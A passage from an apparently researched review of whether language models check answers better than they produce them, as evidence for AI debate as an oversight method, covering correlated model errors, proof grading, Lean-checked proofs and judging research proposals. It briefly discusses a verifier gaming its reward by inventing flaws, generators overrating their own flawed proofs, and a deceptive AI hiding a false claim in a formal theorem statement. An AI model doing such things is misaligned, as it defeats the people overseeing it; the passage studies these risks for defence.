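The 90% figure understates how useful the checking was, because a model that is right the first time has nothing to correct. If 75% of a model's first answers are correct and reflection adds 2.5 percentage points, reflection has removed a tenth of the errors. The gains are also similar to the zero to four points that older models gained by filtering their answers to school maths problems. Checking after the first answer could therefore replace a gap of that size, although the problems were different and often harder.

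Models also check intermediate steps before reaching any answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify these checks in solutions by four reasoning models. Between 85% and 95% only confirmed the earlier step. But a long solution can contain many checks. If each of ten checks independently has a 10% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

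The same researchers built a system that skips checks when similar ones have rarely found errors. It cut the amount of text by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. This shows that many checks are redundant, but the system was designed to keep the useful ones, so the result doesn't show that models could do without checking.

Training on solutions that contain checks may also make a model less likely to err in the first place. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that stopped at the first answer and on solutions that continued until the answer had appeared six times, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longer solutions made the models about four points more accurate, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections.

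Outside mathematics, the evidence that reasoning models repair their own errors is weaker. In *Illusions of reflection*, a 2025 study of an open-ended task, models reflected on failed attempts and tried again. They repeated the same type of failure in 85% of 567 attempts. The average pass rate rose by 3.6 percentage points for reasoning models and 11.1 for other models, though results varied too much to show that reasoning models gained less.

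A direct test would have a reasoning model check two sets of its own solutions, with the same instructions and the same amount of reasoning for each. One set would be ordinary solutions, and for the other, researchers would keep the model from checking its work along the way and stop it at its first answer. Kang and colleagues have shown that stopping it there is feasible. When they cut a solution off at an answer and asked the model to finish, it gave a different answer less than 0.5% of the time.

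A third set of verdicts, from an equally capable but dissimilar model, would show whether the first model can't detect its own mistakes, since each explanation predicts a different pattern of verdicts.

| Explanation | Model checks its unchecked solutions | Model checks its ordinary solutions | Dissimilar model checks the ordinary solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model already checks while producing | Clear gain | Little gain | Little gain |
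| Checking is no easier than producing | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| The model can't see its own mistakes | Little gain | Little gain | Clear gain |

The unchecked solutions would contain more errors, so the researchers would need to report true negative rates and relative gaps as well as gains. They would also need to compare the separate check with using the same computation for new attempts. Each explanation could be partly true, and then the sizes of the gains would matter more than whether there were any.

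Until someone runs this test, a vanished self-verification gap is weak evidence against debate. If the generator has already removed the errors it can detect, its answers have improved and it can still check them. But the remaining errors are ones it missed, and a debate opponent copied from the same model may miss them too.

### Why similar models miss the same errors

Models learn from overlapping text, often with similar architectures and training methods, so different models can pick up the same misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had more options,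 the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for developer and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend is probably not just a result of strong models failing on the hardest questions.

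Newer models also show signs of shared errors. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past share prices, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors fell on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

Similarity between models affects their verdicts as well as their answers. Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Among pairs from different model families, the gain from verification was smaller when the solutions were more similar. We would expect this if verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers, because two models that make the same mistake get matching answers.

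The obvious remedy is to use a checker from another developer, but this may help less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims. Suppose the two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

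p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8%. Using less similar checkers, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers it only to 8.2%, whereas keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing the share of false claims each checker accepts to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

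The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for same-family and mixed-family pairs by reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With that method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

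This doesn't contradict the larger benefit that Lu and colleagues found when models checked answers from other model families. Neither model in these pairs had written the claims, so the test didn't measure whether models tend to accept answers that resemble their own.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives the panel the statistical weight of

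9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. The correct answer here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found almost the same effective number of judges on a test of choosing between responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

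Using two copies of one model as debaters is a reasonable way to expose lies, but a poor way to expose mistakes the copies share. Suppose Bob invents the two-week passport service. Alice, as his copy, knows what he knows about passports, so she is well placed to recognise the invention. But if the model believes the service exists, Alice believes it too. She still has a reason to attack Bob's answer but doesn't know where it is wrong, and a judge may take the lack of a good objection as a sign that none exists.

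Even so, a critic that is a copy of the proposer can help a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the same model proposed and criticised answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a less capable model judged them. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, including those with the strongest debaters, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

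So two copies don't share every error, or at least the critic can point out errors that the weaker judge would have missed. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so when both copies made the same mistake, the judge could be given the same wrong answer by two stronger models.

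## Can models check mathematical proofs better than they write them?

A mathematical proof falls between a school maths problem, which has an answer key, and the choice of a refrigerator, which does not. A proof is either correct or not, but one written in ordinary language can't be checked against a key, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a single step, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. Someone therefore has to read every step and decide whether it follows from the earlier ones.

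The experts who graded language models' proofs for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 90 minutes on average to grade one solution, and reviewing it took another 63 minutes.

### Grading steps and writing them

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent mathematical olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions divided into steps. The researchers discarded unsuitable solutions, leaving 200 with a total of 1,860 steps. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading these and marked 58% of the steps correct.

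Each of the three models then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

However, a verifier can pass this test without being much good. If it tosses a coin, it will agree with the experts on about half the steps of any solution, whereas the share of correct steps in a bad solution can be close to zero. If it calls every step correct, its score will equal the generator's. The verifier's score minus the generator's is

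(wrong steps rejected − correct steps rejected) / all steps,

so the verifier comes out ahead whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, rejected only 10% of the wrong steps in the whole collection. Yet it agreed with the experts on 61% of all steps, more than the 58% that the three stronger models had written correctly.

The grading rule widens the difference further. Experts marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was sound. If the third step of a ten-step solution contains a mistake and all the later steps depend on it, the generator gets credit for only two steps, while a verifier that spots the one mistake and applies the rule gets credit for all ten.

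Verdicts on whole solutions avoid both problems, because each solution counts once and we can measure how many of the accepted solutions are correct. The rates that Pandit and colleagues report imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, and that GPT-5 accepted 36 of those and 10 of the 158 flawed ones. So 78% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 21% of all solutions. That is a gain of 57 points, whereas older models gained zero to four points by filtering their answers to school maths problems.

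Some of the gain could come from GPT-5 recognising which model wrote a solution, since only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct. But rejecting all of Claude's solutions would have raised the share of correct solutions to only 30%. GPT-5 may also have recognised which problems were hard, and the pooled figures don't separate this from skill at judging proofs. They also include other models' solutions, so they don't measure how much GPT-5 would gain by filtering its own. Still, they are better evidence of a real gap than the comparison of steps.

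### Finding the mistake

A model can reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. In another test, the models had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell from 89.7% for judging whole solutions to 70.6% on this test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.7% to 52.5%.

These pairs of figures are on different scales. When judging a whole solution, a model gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof for any reason, and guessing scores 50%. In the other test, it gets credit for a flawed proof only if it picks out the faulty step from about nine. A model that said "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would score about 28%. Always saying "no error" would score 50%, but Gemini did not do that, since it named the faulty step in 53% of the flawed solutions.

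The instructions also differed. When the researchers had each model grade every step and used the first step it marked wrong, GPT-5's score rose to 76.7% and Gemini's to 66.1%. The table below is calculated from the published rates and uses only these step-by-step gradings, so its columns describe the same verdicts.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First error located (of 158) |
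|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 | 26 | 6 |

GPT-5 rejected 41 flawed solutions without locating the first error. It first objected either to a sound step before the error or to a step after it. Gemini did the same in 62 of its rejections. In a debate, an objection one step late may still lead the judge to the mistake, but an objection to a sound step gives a dishonest opponent an easy reply.

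The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones. Models that were better at solving hard maths problems were generally better verifiers, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum level of that ability. In one case, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, marked the step correct without mentioning the gap.

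GPT-5 and Gemini both caught Claude's errors most easily and missed Gemini's most often. Since GPT-5 also had trouble with Gemini's errors, Gemini can't have missed them only because they were its own.

Longer reasoning helped the verifiers, but majority voting did not. With more reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9 on a score that combines the true positive and true negative rates. A majority vote among up to 16 of its quick verdicts barely changed the score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential because each step depends on the ones before it.

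### Verdicts based on style

Proof-judging scores can also reflect cues unrelated to the mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried a crude rule on a widely used set of graded proofs. The rule calls a proof wrong if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it calls the proof right if it contains three dashes in a row, and wrong if it doesn't. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote more of the correct proofs also used dashes to separate sections.

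The same researchers trained a model to judge proofs, and its verdicts improved markedly. They also tested it before and after training on solutions to problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions were right. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose from 60% to 63%, a change within the margin of error. They suspect the model had mostly learned to notice signs of a badly written proof, such as missing justifications. A generator rewarded by such a verifier could learn to write in a better style without getting the mathematics right.

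### Partial credit

Olympiad judges give each proof a mark from 0 to 7, which is harder for models than deciding whether a proof is correct. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark 90 of its own solutions and a second collection written by a dozen models. Its marks differed from the human ones by an average of 1.8 points for its own solutions and 2.3 for the others. Giving every proof the average human mark would have produced slightly smaller errors, of about 1.7 and 1.9 points.

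Most of the grading error came from generous marks for poor proofs. Gemini was much better at separating complete or nearly complete proofs from the rest, and its marks improved when it could consult reference solutions. The study doesn't measure the generator-verifier gap, however. Human marks for Gemini's 90 solutions measure how well it writes proofs for the same problems, but an average error in marks can't be subtracted from the quality of proofs.

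Newer models still disagree with experts. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) examines grading of 48 solutions to United States olympiad problems, in which people had planted errors designed to lose particular numbers of points. It measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The models scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them.

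Ospanov and colleagues say this drop occurs because a model without a reference solution has to work out a correct one before it can grade the attempt. If so, much of the work of checking a proof is producing one. But the study didn't measure how well the models solve the problems, so it can't show whether they grade better than they solve. The results also apply more to examiners than to debate judges, who have to decide which side is right and seldom need to award partial credit.

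### Judging solutions to problems a model can't solve

Debate needs judges who can assess answers they couldn't have produced. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on research-level mathematics problems written by university faculty. For each original problem, they collected nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. They also had the judging models attempt the problems, so the study measured both generation and verification on the same problems.

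Son and colleagues compared the marks that one of the judges, gpt-oss-120B, gave to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. The correct solution got the higher mark about 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even on problems that gpt-oss-120B almost never solved in 64 attempts, the judges gave correct solutions higher marks on average, but the difference shrank sharply as the problems became harder.

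These judges only had to recognise a correct answer that someone else had supplied, as with the invented facts that models could verify but not recall. In a debate, an opposing debater would also try to make a wrong solution convincing.

Wrong solutions could be convincing even without such an opponent. One relied on the false claim that every tree (a connected network without loops) on n numbered points can be built from a smaller tree by adding the last point in one of two ways. Both ways give that point at most two connections, so neither can produce a star-shaped tree with the last point at its centre. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that received above-average marks from the judge but did poorly on a second test. About 71% skipped steps a reader would need, and 31% supported an important claim mainly by citing a known result.

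The second test measures how much seeing a solution helps the model solve closely related problems, on the idea that a correct solution should teach a method that carries over. Ranking solutions this way raised gpt-oss-120B's score on pairs from 71% to 80% with the same number of runs, and it held up better on the hardest problems. Ordinary judging did better on easier contest problems, because the model could often solve the related problems without help. The method also requires related problems with verified answers.

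### Checking the verifier

*Hard2Verify* tested models as released, but developers can also train a model specifically to verify proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They describe this as the lack of a generation-verification gap and set out to create one.

They first trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and then score it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it failed. Experts had scored the training proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But if experts had scored a proof 0.5, the verifier could invent a flaw, give the proof 0.5 and still get the full reward.

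Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on verifiers' reports that experts had rated. Leaving aside a requirement about format, the verifier's reward became

(1 − |its score − expert score|) × quality of its report.

An invented flaw could now reduce the reward to zero even when the score was right. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, so they would not reveal any flaws it systematically misjudges.

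This arrangement follows the sequence that led to the idea of debate, in which an answer is critiqued and the critique is then judged. Shao and colleagues also report that reviewing a criticism is easier than finding the flaw, and that models learn to review criticisms from fewer examples. But in this system no opponent defends the proof or tries to mislead the meta-verifier.

They then trained a proof generator using the verifier's scores. When the generator wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they based 24% of the reward on the accuracy of the generator's assessment and 76% on the quality of the proof. A failed proof could then receive up to 0.24 if the generator accurately explained why it failed, but nothing if the generator rated it perfect.

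As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. A proof received the lowest score any run had given it if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports giving that score, and the full score of 1 if it confirmed no reported flaw. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The procedure fails when every run misses a flaw, because the proof then gets a score of 1 and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

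The trained generator could distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones. When it made 32 attempts at each of 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it rated highest scored well above the average attempt. This is a best-of-N gap with generation measured on the same problems, but the scores came from the verifier used to train the generator, so both may miss the same errors.

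Human experts graded the model's final competition proofs, which is stronger evidence that the system works. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. It also used a lot of computation. For each of the hardest problems, it started by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision.

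A weaker verifier may be enough if it is told what to look for. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, with a 20-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge had a detailed marking scheme for every problem, and the trained model did far better than others of its size. But a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, had written the marking schemes, so part of the verification came from outside the judge.

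### Proofs that a computer can check

Another way to widen the gap is to require more from the generator, such as a proof written in Lean. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and every step of a proof so precisely that a computer can confirm each step follows. A false step fails the check however convincing it sounds. The verifier can then reject any answer that lacks a proof it can check, which is the strong position described earlier.

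On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, each with a Lean version. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. Both calculations consider every way to pick one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiply the numbers in each pick. The permanent is the sum of these products, while the determinant gives half of them a minus sign before adding.

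The signs make a large difference. The determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut. As the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power of n can be written as exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so both bounds exceed every fixed power. The results exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because there plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

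According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version has 73,000 lines. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models the same month came with 17.4 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but the computer checks every line, so nobody has to.

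But the computer can't check whether the theorem written in Lean is the one people intended. 凤凰网 points out that someone still has to check that no assumption is missing and no definition has changed. For example, the methods of calculation covered by VP ≠ VNP may use constants as well as the numbers in the table. If the formal definition left out constants, the proof could pass every check and still establish only a weaker theorem. To rule this out, a person needs to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but not the proof.

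Checking that the formal statement means what it should matters more when the generator also writes that statement. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says that Claude wrote Anthropic's proof, the paper and the Lean version. A system trying to deceive its checkers could not hide a false step in the Lean proof, so it would have to hide the deception in the statement or a definition. People can guard against this by writing the formal statement themselves before the system starts work.

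If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the gap between checking and writing proofs is as large as it can be. Even if a generator succeeds in only one attempt out of a hundred, every proof that passes the check is correct, a verifier gain of 99 points. However, part of this gap exists because proofs are harder to write in Lean, where Anthropic's version runs to about a thousand lines for each page of the paper. The check also rejects sound proofs that nobody has translated into Lean, so a failed check is only weak evidence that a theorem is false.

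Even experts can trust a proof before they understand it, and AI-written papers are making it harder for mathematicians to keep up. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a result in quantum information that OpenAI has since strengthened. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct, partly because it reportedly has a formal version, but expects to need time to digest it. A formal proof is enough for a judge who only has to decide whether a theorem is true. It helps less with deciding what to do with the result or whether the theorem was worth proving, since neither question has a formal statement to check.

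## Do models judge better than they produce when there is no answer key?

Open-ended questions have no answer key, and only expert judgement or later events can settle them. Examples are whether a theorem was worth proving and which research plan is most likely to succeed. People need debate most for these questions, because a supervisor with an answer key or a formal proof can use that instead. If the gaps found on maths problems disappear on open-ended questions, we learn little from them about the cases that matter.

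When a question has no answer key, most studies score a model's judgment by asking experts which ideas are better and measuring how often the model agrees with them. Researchers could also wait to see how a plan turns out, but that takes time, and the result also depends on how well someone carries it out.

### What agreement with experts can show

Experts disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can score. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

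share of pairs on which two experts agree = q² + (1 − q)².

If each expert is independently right on 80% of pairs, two experts agree with each other on 68% of them. A perfect judge would agree with either expert on 80%. A model that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may therefore still be far from perfect.

If two experts agree on only 53% of pairs, each is right about 62% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match an expert's choices only about 62% of the time. A model that scored 60% would be close to that maximum, but it would be mediocre if the experts were right 80% of the time.

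The calculation fails if experts share a bias, because they then agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a model can score well by having the same bias. It also fails if experts disagree because they value different things, since there may then be no single right answer.

### Choosing between AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) dealt with this problem by looking for cases on which experts agree. It began with 93 proposals that researchers wrote for four-month AI safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. One question was what research would help if defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) do well in tests but fail against new attacks. The final collection had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

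Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, so a researcher who gave in to a partner would not raise the measured agreement.

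Researchers from different pairs agreed on 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question before the discussions, and on 49% afterwards. When the researcher whose judgement was being tested reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each of these figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. Agreement may have depended more on confidence than on discussion.

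Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct such mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

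For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, 74 of which compare proposals for different questions. To estimate how well people do, they drew scores from researchers in the other discussion pair. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

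The 19 models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Noise in the experts' labels explains little of this shortfall. By the formula above, 77% agreement means each expert picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model that matches 60% of such labels picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, so correcting for the noise raises its accuracy by only four points.

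With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. If 19 models had guessed at random, we would expect the best score to be nearly 60%. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, with a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs that compare proposals for different questions.

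If that 69% comes from the same conditions as the overall 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that compare proposals for the same question. That is well below chance, which suggests a consistent preference that the experts did not share. Baig and colleagues think the models likely favored proposals that answered the question better, although both the researchers and the models had been told not to focus on this. The models' explanations relied on the question 42% of the time for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for other pairs. With the question hidden, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

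Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability a model gave to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the scores were averages over both orders.

Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

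TASTE compares quick judgements, and more time might change both scores. The schedule gave researchers about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four to discuss it with a colleague, which is not enough time to read the earlier work that a proposal builds on. The models typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), including their reasoning. The comparison also favours the researchers, because each model judged without discussing the proposal with anyone.

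The way the proposals were produced may also have made the test unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 drafted 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, based largely on its own ratings, cut these to three. This would have removed most of the flaws Opus 4.6 could recognise before the researchers saw the proposals. Similarly, when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the maths answers those models had rated highest, the generator-verifier gap shrank almost to zero within a few rounds. A score near chance on TASTE may mean that models can't improve much on a choice another model has already made, rather than that they can't judge research proposals at all. A test that included the rejected drafts would help to distinguish these explanations.

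### Why models seem to judge better in other studies

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in *Ideation Arena*. They gave 14 language models and ten versions of specialised research agents the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by a published computer science paper, and asked each to propose a new method. Then 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 comparisons between proposals without knowing which system had written them. When the same 14 models judged the pairs, they matched the researchers' overall preferences between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring highest.

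These pairs contain a clue that TASTE lacks, because the proposals come from systems of very different quality. Chen and colleagues converted the votes into ratings like those of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The ratings ranged from 675 to 1294. By a rough calculation from these ratings, a rule that always chose the proposal from the higher-rated system would match the researchers about 73% of the time, slightly more often than the best judge did. (This assumes that every two systems met equally often.)

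Proposals from the top systems contained formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while those from the bottom systems were often short and vague. A judge could therefore do well by recognising a stronger system's style, without being able to tell that system's good ideas from its bad ones. In TASTE, one system wrote everything, so judges couldn't use differences in style between systems.

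Feasibility was the hardest quality for the models to judge, and only three of the 14 matched the researchers on it more than 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that models have trouble recognising ideas that sound plausible but have weak methods. *SoundnessBench*, another 2026 benchmark, also examines whether proposals are methodologically sound. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for models' tendency to be too optimistic.

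Two researchers who saw the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time, which suggests almost no consensus. A second measure of their agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.61, which suggests moderate consensus. The measures may differ because they treat ties differently. The 56.8% may therefore not be comparable with the judges' scores, so it does not show that the judges outperformed the researchers.

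In two studies, some models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Liu, Yang and colleagues had three experts and five models score 72 research ideas from six systems. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43. In *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems. Their scores correlated at 0.56, and those of the three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

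That last comparison flatters the models slightly. An average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match. If a third expert's scores correlated at 0.56 with each of the other two, they would correlate with the average at

0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63.

The best models were therefore probably a little worse than another expert would have been, although 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

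As in *Ideation Arena*, differences between the systems could account for much of the agreement. Liu, Yang and colleagues removed the systems' names but did not rewrite the ideas in a common format, and their own results show that presentation affects scores. They had the agents expand short descriptions of ideas into detailed plans without changing the main idea, and two models scored both versions. For one workflow, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while importance scores fell slightly. The researchers conclude that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed the description is.

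Part of that increase may be deserved, since working out the details could improve a plan. But the experts and the judges agreed least about soundness. If a model's judgment of a plan's soundness depends heavily on how detailed the write-up is, a debater could win by adding detail to a bad plan.

The largest study is less favourable to the models. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. The researchers collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and whether the scientist would pursue it.

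The correlation between three model judges' scores and the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35. The judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists scored weak ones harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. When models compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, but their preferences changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

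The judges were older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which may explain part of the result. The scientists also knew things about their own research that the models did not. Each pair also contained two hypotheses about the same puzzle, so judges had fewer differences in subject and presentation to guide them.

| What experts and models judged | Who wrote it | Agreement among experts | Agreement of models with experts |
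|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety proposals, in pairs | One system, after selection by a model | 77% | 41–60% |
| Computer science proposals, in pairs | 24 systems | 56.8% | 59.5–72.6% |
| Hypotheses in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, in pairs | 26 models | Not measured on these pairs | 53–61% |
| AI research ideas, scored singly | Six systems | Correlation of 0.57 | Correlation of 0.43–0.59 |
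| Machine learning proposals, scored singly | Nine systems | Correlation of 0.56 | Correlation of 0.51–0.59 for the top three |

The most consistent explanation for these differences is that models agree with experts when the ideas differ visibly in quality or detail, and much less when one system has written and filtered them all. Model strength alone doesn't explain the differences. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, while the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro matched researchers about 70% of the time in *Ideation Arena*. Stronger judges can still do better within a single study, as they did in *InsightPro*. Low agreement among experts doesn't explain the differences either, because TASTE kept only pairs on which experts' agreement was fairly high, and models still did worst there.

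No one has directly tested whether the judges' scores mostly reflect recognition of the stronger system. Chen and colleagues could check this with their existing votes by looking only at pairs from equally rated systems. If the judges' scores fell towards 50% on those pairs, recognition of the stronger system would explain most of their overall scores.

### Can training supply the missing judgement?

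Bao and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict scientists' preferences to some extent, so poor scores do not show that those preferences are too inconsistent to predict. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' ratings. On pairs of hypotheses it had not seen, the biology version matched the scientists' judgements of novelty 69% of the time, feasibility 62%, and likelihood of being true 67%. The social science version scored 64%, 62% and 67%, respectively.

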